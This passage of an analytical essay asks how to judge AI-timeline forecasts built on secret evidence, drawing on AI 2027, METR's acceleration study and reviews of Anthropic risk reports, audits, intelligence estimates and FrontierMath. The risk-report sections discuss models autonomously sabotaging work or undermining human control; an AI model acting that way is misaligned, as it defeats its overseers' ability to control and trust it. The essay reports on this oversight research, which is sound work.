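A bigger difficulty is that a scenario describes one possible future without giving a probability for each event, so it can't be graded with a proper scoring rule. The scenario's writers chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario is therefore roughly what they expected and doesn't count heavily against them. For the same reason, superintelligence arriving in 2027 shouldn't count as something they confidently predicted.

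FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, was its most conservative contributor and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality, and began revising its own forecasts. FutureSearch's assessment is better evidence than the authors' own because it had disagreed with them, though it was not independent of the project.

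Kokotajlo and Lifland also revised their dates. FutureSearch reports that during 2025 Kokotajlo's median for an AI better than a leading company's best engineers moved later, to 2029, and Lifland's to about 2032. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters do change their minds, but if the milestone arrives in 2027, admirers will be able to quote the scenario and critics the 2032 median, both accurately. The fair method is to score every version for the time it stood.

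### A model that anyone could take apart

*AI 2027* came with a computer model that forecast when AI would write code better than people. In June 2025 a computational physicist who had read the model's code published a long critique of it. The physicist mainly criticized a curve that each of the model's two main forecasters gave about a 40% chance of being right.

The curve tracked the longest programming task that an AI could usually complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. It started at 15 minutes and doubled after 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

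4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, and by the end an AI can complete a task of any length, however weak it was at the start. One reader tested this by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The full model, which also includes slower curves, still gave 2026 as the most likely date, although the median moved to 2035.

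The physicist thought the forecasters had chosen the 10% with very little evidence, and that the code and charts made a guess look like a calculation. Another commenter said that if the numbers came mostly from the forecasters' intuitions, readers should treat the forecast as the opinion of smart people with a good record rather than an extrapolated trend.

Lifland and his co-authors conceded several mistakes, promised corrections and paid the physicist $500. Lifland agreed that the model's many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust it. But he argued that any forecast of AGI depends on quantities nobody has measured, and that publishing the model showed which parts relied on judgement and let other people improve it.

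The criticism of the curve was right, and the fact that an outsider could make it supports the authors' reply. A forecaster who keeps the reasoning secret gives up this kind of correction. Checking the forecast against events would not have exposed the flaw either. AI progress has since been fast enough that someone who saw only the dates might think the model was sound, or even too cautious. They would not learn that the model's most likely date would have been about the same for an AI that could do almost nothing.

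### What changed in November 2026

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier. They had a newer model and more evidence, and felt "somewhat more confident".

Less than three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues worked out from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its factor is 2^0.8 = 1.74). The probability of a factor that high by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, which was the most aggressive.

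The new figure put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, after it had seemed to be behind for a year and a half. The team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. They named METR's report as their biggest single reason. Several simple extrapolations also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but some used the same acceleration or relied on Anthropic staff's accounts of their own productivity. The team had not worked out why its model failed.

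Much of the evidence for the factor of 1.7 is secret. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

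METR's published results, which come from a combined benchmark score, give the doubling some public support. But the score includes models Anthropic has not released, so outsiders can't reproduce it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models.

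AI's share of the credit has less public support. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI were redacted. A reader who started from 1.4 and accepted METR's 80% would get a factor of 1.4^0.8 = 1.3. Cutting AI's share to half as well would give 1.2. The difference between those figures and the 1.7 that so surprised the forecasters largely depends on trusting METR's judgement of evidence it couldn't show.

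Cotra found a way to check the claim from outside. Progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power, so doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If discovering methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the researchers' work would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She estimated about ten times after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

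The agreement is encouraging but not very strong, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised. People inside the companies had been saying for months that their secret information pointed to short timelines, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimated factor of at least 1.5. In the spring, the AI Futures Project had decided not to give such insiders' claims much weight. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the most careful outside forecasters, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

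On this question, insiders with hidden reasons seem to have forecast more accurately than outsiders with better public records. But it is only one question, and METR's answer rests on data from the same company as many of those insiders. The insiders' main prediction, the full automation of AI research, also hasn't happened yet. The episode is a good reason to take hidden evidence seriously, though not to believe everyone who claims to have some.

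### Does skill last, and does it carry over?

Forecasting skill persists from year to year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year, and that the correlation between people's accuracy in successive years was about 0.65. If accuracy were pure luck, the correlation would have been near zero. However, the questions were similar in both years.

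There is less reason to expect skill in one subject to carry over to another. Hadshar cautioned in 2023 that there was little evidence that superforecasters' advantage extended to technical fields like AI or to distant dates, and the results on the four AI questions have since provided some evidence that it doesn't. Subject expertise isn't a reliable substitute for forecasting skill. In an earlier study of 284 political and economic experts, Tetlock found that specialists were hardly more accurate inside their own fields than outside them, and that famous experts did worse than obscure ones.

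Written reasons can help a reader tell good forecasters from bad ones. In 2022 Christopher Karvetski, Tetlock and others analysed the explanations that people had written in several tournaments. The best forecasters more often compared an event with similar past cases, and they weighed conflicting arguments instead of listing those on one side. Keeping reasons secret therefore denies readers a clue they could have used long before the forecast resolved. The analysis doesn't show that publishing reasons makes anyone more accurate, since a careful person could write the same notes and keep them private.

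For AGI forecasts, the most important question is whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones, and the records provide almost no evidence on this. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate people did not lean towards either side of the argument about these risks, so a reader can't settle it by siding with them. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts, because nobody knows yet whose long-term forecasts are right.

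The long-term forecasts may not be stable enough to score. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and about 75% by 2100. Hadshar reports that a survey some months later asked them directly about AGI by 2070, which it defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world just as much. They gave it a 13% chance, lower than their earlier forecast for 2050. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

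Short-term records are still useful for screening out people who forecast badly. Members of the public who answered the tournament's questions did far worse than both superforecasters and experts, and a listener could reasonably ignore anyone who did as badly. But a listener can't use these records to decide between two competent people who disagree about AGI.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%, although only five experts answered. The result will favour the experts by a factor of 9 if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 if he hasn't.

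## How a trusted reviewer can vouch for reasoning that stays secret

When a track record can't show whether a secret argument is right, somebody has to read the argument. In the discussion below her 2019 essay, Taylor suggested that a forecaster who can't publish could show the reasoning to a trusted arbiter. Another participant, Vaniver, asked whether such arbiters existed, since people often earn general trust through private impressions, such as a conversation in which they seemed sensible. Taylor replied that probably no arbiter would satisfy everyone, but a forecaster who wants to convince a particular person only has to find somebody they both trust.

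A forecaster who needs money from one foundation can look for a reviewer whom that foundation respects. Convincing the public is much harder because it would take several reviewers, each respected by different people.

Another participant, Tomáš Gavenčiak, warned that a credible endorsement can draw dangerous attention. If a respected researcher confirms that somebody has found a short route to AGI, rivals learn that it is worth looking for one. In a story from the same discussion, the US government justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, although the figures didn't support this. Soviet planners assumed that the Americans were being rational and must have a secret use for it, so they built their own. A reviewer's endorsement would give rivals a better clue than the Soviets had. Reviewers should therefore describe the subject no more precisely than listeners need, and sometimes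 share their verdict only with the funder or government that has to act on it.

### From a secret file to a signed statement

For Jane Doe's chip forecast, a full review could combine the seals described earlier with terms like those AI companies have already agreed with outside reviewers:

1. Jane Doe and her doubters agree on the questions and on the words the reviewers may use to answer them. Each reviewer might choose between "sound", "unsound" and "can't tell", and give a probability for the chip. A fixed set of answers makes it harder to reveal the method by accident, and leaves her no room to bargain over an unwelcome verdict.
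2. They choose the reviewers. She could name one, the doubters could name a sceptic, and both sides could agree on a third. She lists all three in her ledger before anyone reads anything.
3. She seals the reasoning and the evidence in a hash tree and gets a timestamp.
4. The reviewers sign a secrecy agreement, read the file, question her, and check that the file matches the seal. Reading it on an offline computer that she provides would reduce the risk of a leak.
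5. They publish a signed attestation, which she can check for leaked secrets but cannot veto.

The attestation could be quite short:

> On 20 January 2027 we read the 14 pages of reasoning and the experimental results sealed in entry 12 of Jane Doe's ledger. We saw her code but did not rerun the experiment. She withheld the name of a collaborator. Two of us consider the argument sound. The third thinks the experiment is too small to support it. Our probabilities for the chip are 55%, 50% and 25%.

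The forecaster has to list her reviewers in advance. Otherwise, she could consult many people and mention only those who approved. If each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of approving an unsound argument, asking five gives a 67% chance of at least one approval. Selective opening of sealed documents creates the same problem, and readers can handle it the same way here, by counting a listed reviewer who never reports as a rejection.

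METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from an early AI review, a pilot with four companies. Any of them could leave silently until it had approved the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### How the seal fixes what the reviewers read

Suppose an AI system does design a chip in 2028, but by a method Jane Doe never considered. Without a seal, she could write a new argument that predicts this method and say the reviewers had approved it. They might remember otherwise, but their secrecy agreement could prevent them from explaining how the two arguments differ.

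If the forecaster has sealed her reasoning and evidence, each reviewer checks them against the root she published and quotes that root in the attestation. An argument substituted later would not match the root. The reviewers can return every page and keep only the root, which is 64 characters long. If the argument is safe to publish in 2035, anyone will be able to confirm that it is the text the reviewers read and judge whether they should have approved it.

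Forecasters will often revise an argument after reviewers criticise it, so the attestation has to identify the version reviewed. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of an Anthropic report about sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and published a separate document on each. Dates are enough to identify a version as long as both sides agree on which text had which date. A hash of each version would remove the need for that agreement.

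A seal can't show that the file was complete. Jane Doe could leave out a second experiment that failed, and the reviewers would approve an argument she knew to be weak. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a partial remedy. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers. To check for misrepresentation, METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

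Jane Doe's reviewers could ask her to sign a statement that she knows of no other result that would substantially lower the probability she forecasts, and then question her collaborators separately. A determined liar could still deceive the reviewers, but would need the collaborators' help.

### What exactly the reviewer vouches for

A reviewer can most easily vouch that the reasoning exists, which only requires checking that the file contains an argument about the forecast. This rules out forecasters who have nothing written down, but a bluffer can now have an AI model write a plausible argument in minutes, so this kind of attestation provides little assurance.

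Vouching that the reasoning is sound takes much more work. The reviewer has to judge whether the premises are credible and whether the conclusion follows, and should ideally rerun the experiment. METR's 2025 review gave each of Anthropic's main claims separate grades for the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis and METR's agreement with the claim. For example, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk but found significant, though not critical, problems with both the information and the analysis, which a single overall approval would have hidden.

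A sound argument may also fail to support the stated probability. Jane Doe's experiment could be genuine and her inference reasonable, yet justify only 40%. The reviewers should therefore write down their own probabilities before and after reading. Suppose the sceptic moves from 15% to 35%, which raises the odds from 0.176 to 0.538, a Bayes factor of about 3. A listener who began at 20%, trusts the sceptic's judgement and knows none of the hidden evidence could apply the same factor and reach 43%. The factor is more useful than the sceptic's final probability alone, which depends partly on the sceptic's starting probability.

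Judging whether the reasoning is hazardous may require a different expert from judging the forecast, because someone who can assess a forecast may know little about what a rival laboratory could do with it. Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR agreed that everything Anthropic had removed could either help people misuse AI or harm the company commercially, but did not say publicly which passages belonged to which group. Reviewers of a secret forecast should separate dangerous passages from commercially sensitive ones, because danger is the forecaster's only reason for not publishing.

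### How far two reviewers should move a listener

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. Approval then has a Bayes factor of 4. If a listener initially gives the argument a 25% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 3, approval raises the odds to 4 to 3, or 57%. Approval from a second reviewer with the same error rates, who errs independently of the first, raises them to 16 to 3, or 84%.

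Now suppose the two reviewers share a bias. Of all unsound arguments, 15% rest on an assumption that both reviewers find obvious, and both always approve those. Each still approves 20% of unsound arguments overall, so each must approve about 5.9% of the other 85%. The chance that both approve an unsound argument is

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² = 0.153

The chance that both reviewers approve an unsound argument is now 0.153, compared with 0.04 when their mistakes were unrelated. If they still judge sound arguments independently, the chance that both approve a sound one is 0.64. The Bayes factor is therefore 0.64/0.153 = 4.2, which raises belief to 58%, only one percentage point higher than with one reviewer.

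A sceptic's approval would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the sceptic approves only half of sound arguments and 5% of unsound ones, and makes mistakes independently of the first reviewer. If both approve, the odds that the reasoning is sound become 40 to 3, or 93%. A listener who gave the event a 70% chance if the reasoning was sound and 20% if it wasn't would then put the event's overall chance at 67%, up from 32.5%. If the sceptic rejects the argument, the listener's belief that the reasoning is sound falls from 57% to 41%, still well above the original 25%. A forecaster with a good argument therefore has much more to gain than to lose by including a sceptic.

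These error rates are invented. Experiments on auditors give some idea of how often real reviewers miss problems, but a listener will usually have to guess how much two reviewers think alike.

### Outside reviews of AI laboratories' secret reports

The closest practice in AI is the outside review of risk reports, in which a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are about present danger more than the future, but the company withholds part of the evidence from the public and lets an outside reviewer read it. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

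METR began by reviewing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. A small METR team received the draft on 20 August 2025, with and without the planned redactions. The team also read Anthropic's internal review and samples of test data. The redactions covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed.

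METR could publicly criticise the redactions as long as it revealed nothing confidential. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text before publication and asked for no changes. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to METR's list of assumptions. METR agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant disagreements and nine minor ones. OpenAI had similarly checked METR's evaluation of GPT-5. According to Sato, who works at METR, the redactions in that evaluation covered details of a similar list, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and none affected METR's conclusions.

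When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research.

Two reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August were published under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped them from publishing it, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact confidential information,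 but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Reading both versions also let METR compare Anthropic's private and public claims. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

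METR's study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research had the same terms as the later review. Despite the heavy redactions, METR could publish a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed. Jane Doe's reviewers could easily face the same problem, which is another reason to settle the wording before they read anything.

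Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses.

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

In all these cases the company decided whom to let in. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the acceleration study, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Access may matter more than money, because a reviewer whose work depends on seeing secrets has a reason not to offend the people who hold them. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning shares in the company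 or depending on it, but they don't remove that incentive.

Jane Doe could reduce the problem by letting her doubters choose at least one reviewer, and by having a third party pay all the reviewers a fixed fee before they read the file, so that their pay doesn't depend on their verdict.

Friendships between reviewers and the people they review are harder to deal with. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

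METR has published its disagreements with Anthropic, which shows that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes. But friends who work in the same building may share mistaken assumptions without noticing, and shared mistakes made the second reviewer in the example almost worthless. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand the subject. A better panel for Jane Doe would pair an AI researcher who knows her field with a chip designer who has no interest in AGI and no friends at the laboratories.

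### When nobody is expert enough

Even an honest, independent reviewer may not know how to judge the argument. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety as if the science were more advanced than it is. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could easily confirm or refute. She worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

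Her objection is even stronger against a secret argument about AGI. An accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements and accounting rules, but a reviewer of Jane Doe's argument must rely mostly on personal judgement. Reviewers can respond by vouching for smaller claims, which are less impressive but more reliable. They might confirm that the experiment took place, that the results match Doe's description, and that the argument would fail without those results, while admitting that they disagree about what the results imply for 2028.

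### Every reader is another possible leak

The secret can leak through any reviewer, whether by carelessness, theft or a change of heart. If each reviewer independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with three reviewers and 33% with twenty. The number of people with access also tends to grow. METR's 2025 review began with a small team, but METR later got permission to share information about the report with the rest of its core staff.

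Reviewers who hold many companies' secrets are also attractive targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

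In the example, a like-minded second reviewer raised belief by one percentage point, while a sceptic raised it by 36. Both add the same risk of a leak, so Jane Doe should choose a few reviewers who think differently from one another.

The people who have to act on a forecast may still want to read the evidence themselves. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR study. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December. White repeated the company's reason for the redactions and accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a reply with the same title, sent the same day, Byrne (2026) argued that a reason for not publishing the material did not justify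 keeping it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

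## How well reviewers of secret evidence have worked

Most people can't do what Byrne did and ask for a confidential copy of secret evidence. They have to rely on whoever has seen it, as the public already does with factory audits, intelligence reports and, since December 2026, warnings about encryption. In several of these cases the truth came out later, so we can check how well the people with access did.

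### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state requires heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Plants traditionally chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Roughly half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

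Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

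These figures show how little a captured reviewer's approval is worth. Only 41% of plants met the limit, but 93% got a clean report. Even if auditors never failed a plant that deserved to pass, a clean report raised the chance that a plant met the limit from 41% to just

41 / 93 = 44%

If the 80% drop in false approvals applied equally to particulates, dirty plants with clean reports would fall from 52% of all plants to about 10%. A clean report would then raise the chance that a plant was clean to 41/51, or about 80%.

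The researchers introduced all the reforms at once, so the main comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The analogy with AI forecasts is also limited, because an engineer can take another reading from the same chimney a few weeks later. But if a second panel rejects an argument about AGI that the first panel approved, both may have been honest. Rechecks would work better on the factual parts of a secret file, such as whether someone else can replicate an experiment's result.

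### Scoring classified forecasts

Intelligence analysts are closer to AI forecasters, since they make predictions from evidence most readers will never see. David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from classified Canadian reports on the Middle East and Africa, written over about six years. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, which is rare in intelligence work.

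The forecasts were very good, accounting for about 76% of the variance in outcomes. This figure is the resolution part of the Brier score divided by the uncertainty part. The invented forecaster who said 90% or 10% and was right nine times in ten would get 64%. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple statistical correction removed much of this underconfidence.

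The findings warrant caution because Barnes had managed the analysts, and outsiders can't compare his and Mandel's judgements with the classified wording. The study also didn't compare the analysts with other forecasters answering the same questions, so some of their accuracy may be due to easy questions. It doesn't show that secret information helped, either. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the best forecasters in a public tournament had been about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with classified access. But that comparison set a carefully weighted average of many people's forecasts against an internal prediction market, and the averaging method could explain much of the gap.

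Most of the Canadian forecasts were about events months away, so the analysts could learn from their mistakes. Someone forecasting that AGI will arrive in 2035 gets no such feedback. The study is good evidence that people can forecast well while keeping their reasons secret, but weak evidence that they can do so for something that has never happened.

### Iraq in 2002 and Ukraine in 2022

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons in under three weeks. They wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of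 their pre-war judgments.

The claim about biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him freely, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. Many analysts and officials endorsed the claim, but hardly any had examined its source, so their agreement was little evidence that it was true.

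The nuclear claim relied on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for a revived nuclear programme inadequate. Both objections were in the classified estimate. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed about the tubes, so readers could not tell that these were the people who knew most about centrifuges.

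Outsiders even rechecked the claims before the war. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the head of the international nuclear agency told the Security Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Both findings were right, but American and British leaders discounted them and went to war. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements, though many critics think it looked for pressure too narrowly.

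This history made people suspicious when American officials began warning in late 2021 that Russia might invade Ukraine with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price announced that Russia was planning a fake video of an attack as a pretext for war. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence, Price replied, in effect, that his announcement was the declassified information. French and German officials had much of the same intelligence and doubted that Russia would launch a full invasion, but it did so on 24 February.

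Unlike the claims about Iraq, the warning about Ukraine came with some evidence that anyone could check. Private satellite companies published photographs of the troops, and Russians filmed tanks passing on trains. The evidence that stayed secret was mainly about what the Kremlin intended to do with the troops. The warning was also specific, and events would soon show whether it was right.

But the same agencies badly misjudged how the war would go. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. Intercepted plans can show that an army will attack without showing how well the other side will defend itself. A laboratory's secret results might similarly show that a training method works but give little indication of how soon it will lead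 to AGI.

The Iraq estimate resembles an AI forecast more closely than the Ukraine warning does. It used ambiguous technical evidence to predict, several years ahead, how quickly someone could build a dangerous technology. Its failure is discouraging, although one failure doesn't show how often such estimates fail.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

In AI, an outside body can seem independent while hiding a tie to the company it tests. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath and kept nearly all its problems private so that developers couldn't train on them, so outsiders relied on Epoch's word that the test was sound. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

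OpenAI had paid for the test, owned its problems, and could see a large share of the questions and solutions. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support until the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of the arrangement in January 2025, when a user called Meemi described it on LessWrong. Some said they might not have contributed had they known.

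Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open and said the contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the o3 launch. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch then published the terms of ownership and access, promised to tell contributors about funding in future, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

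Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Epoch said that OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different set of problems, and the public model was not the one from December.

The problems that Epoch withheld allowed a better check. In January 2026 Epoch reported that, in the hardest part of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of 20 problems that OpenAI had never seen, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have done better on the problems OpenAI had access to.

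FrontierMath measured what a model could already do, which is much easier to verify than a forecast. The undisclosed payment still damaged trust, even though the test seems to have been fair. If Jane Doe's reviewers have taken money from her or her employer, they should say so in the attestation, because readers who find out later will doubt the rest of it.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

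On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of America's classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It cited undisclosed weaknesses that AI companies had found in encryption already in use. This is a rare case of governments asking the public to act on secret evidence about what AI can do.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been holding secret talks since the summer with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

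Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Asked who had made the discovery, he referred questions to the NSA. It is unclear whether British cryptographers checked the mathematics themselves.

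Eight technology companies also endorsed the government's advice, but a company can sensibly support a faster upgrade without having seen the discovery, so their endorsements don't confirm it. The best corroboration is that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. They also consulted the government on what to disclose and when, so their public statement and the government's are not independent.

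Outside experts mostly took the NSA's warning seriously but disagreed about what it meant. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, thought it was probably important because the NSA "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". He was surprised at first because the newer algorithms have had less study and might be easier for AI to attack. Soghoian noted that many cryptographers deeply distrust the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes, and raised the possibility that the agency already knew of the weaknesses. He understands that the experts who know the details have sworn secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

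Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were at risk. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, replied that the agency's earlier guidance already specified the larger alternatives, so he would expect the same choices whether or not there was a new attack. If he is right, the list is almost no evidence either way about a secret attack (a Bayes factor close to 1). On SMBlog, Bellovin added that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, so its urgency may not apply to everyone else.

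The secrecy caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published its separate attack on structured lattices, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's warning as a response to that research. Whitehouse rejected the connection the next day, and Anthropic and OpenAI did so on 5 December. According to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026), Cloudflare head Matthew Prince, who had told people to assume RSA was affected, then only advised them to follow the NSA's guidelines, which accept long RSA keys as a stopgap. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that a US official told people not to hoard food.

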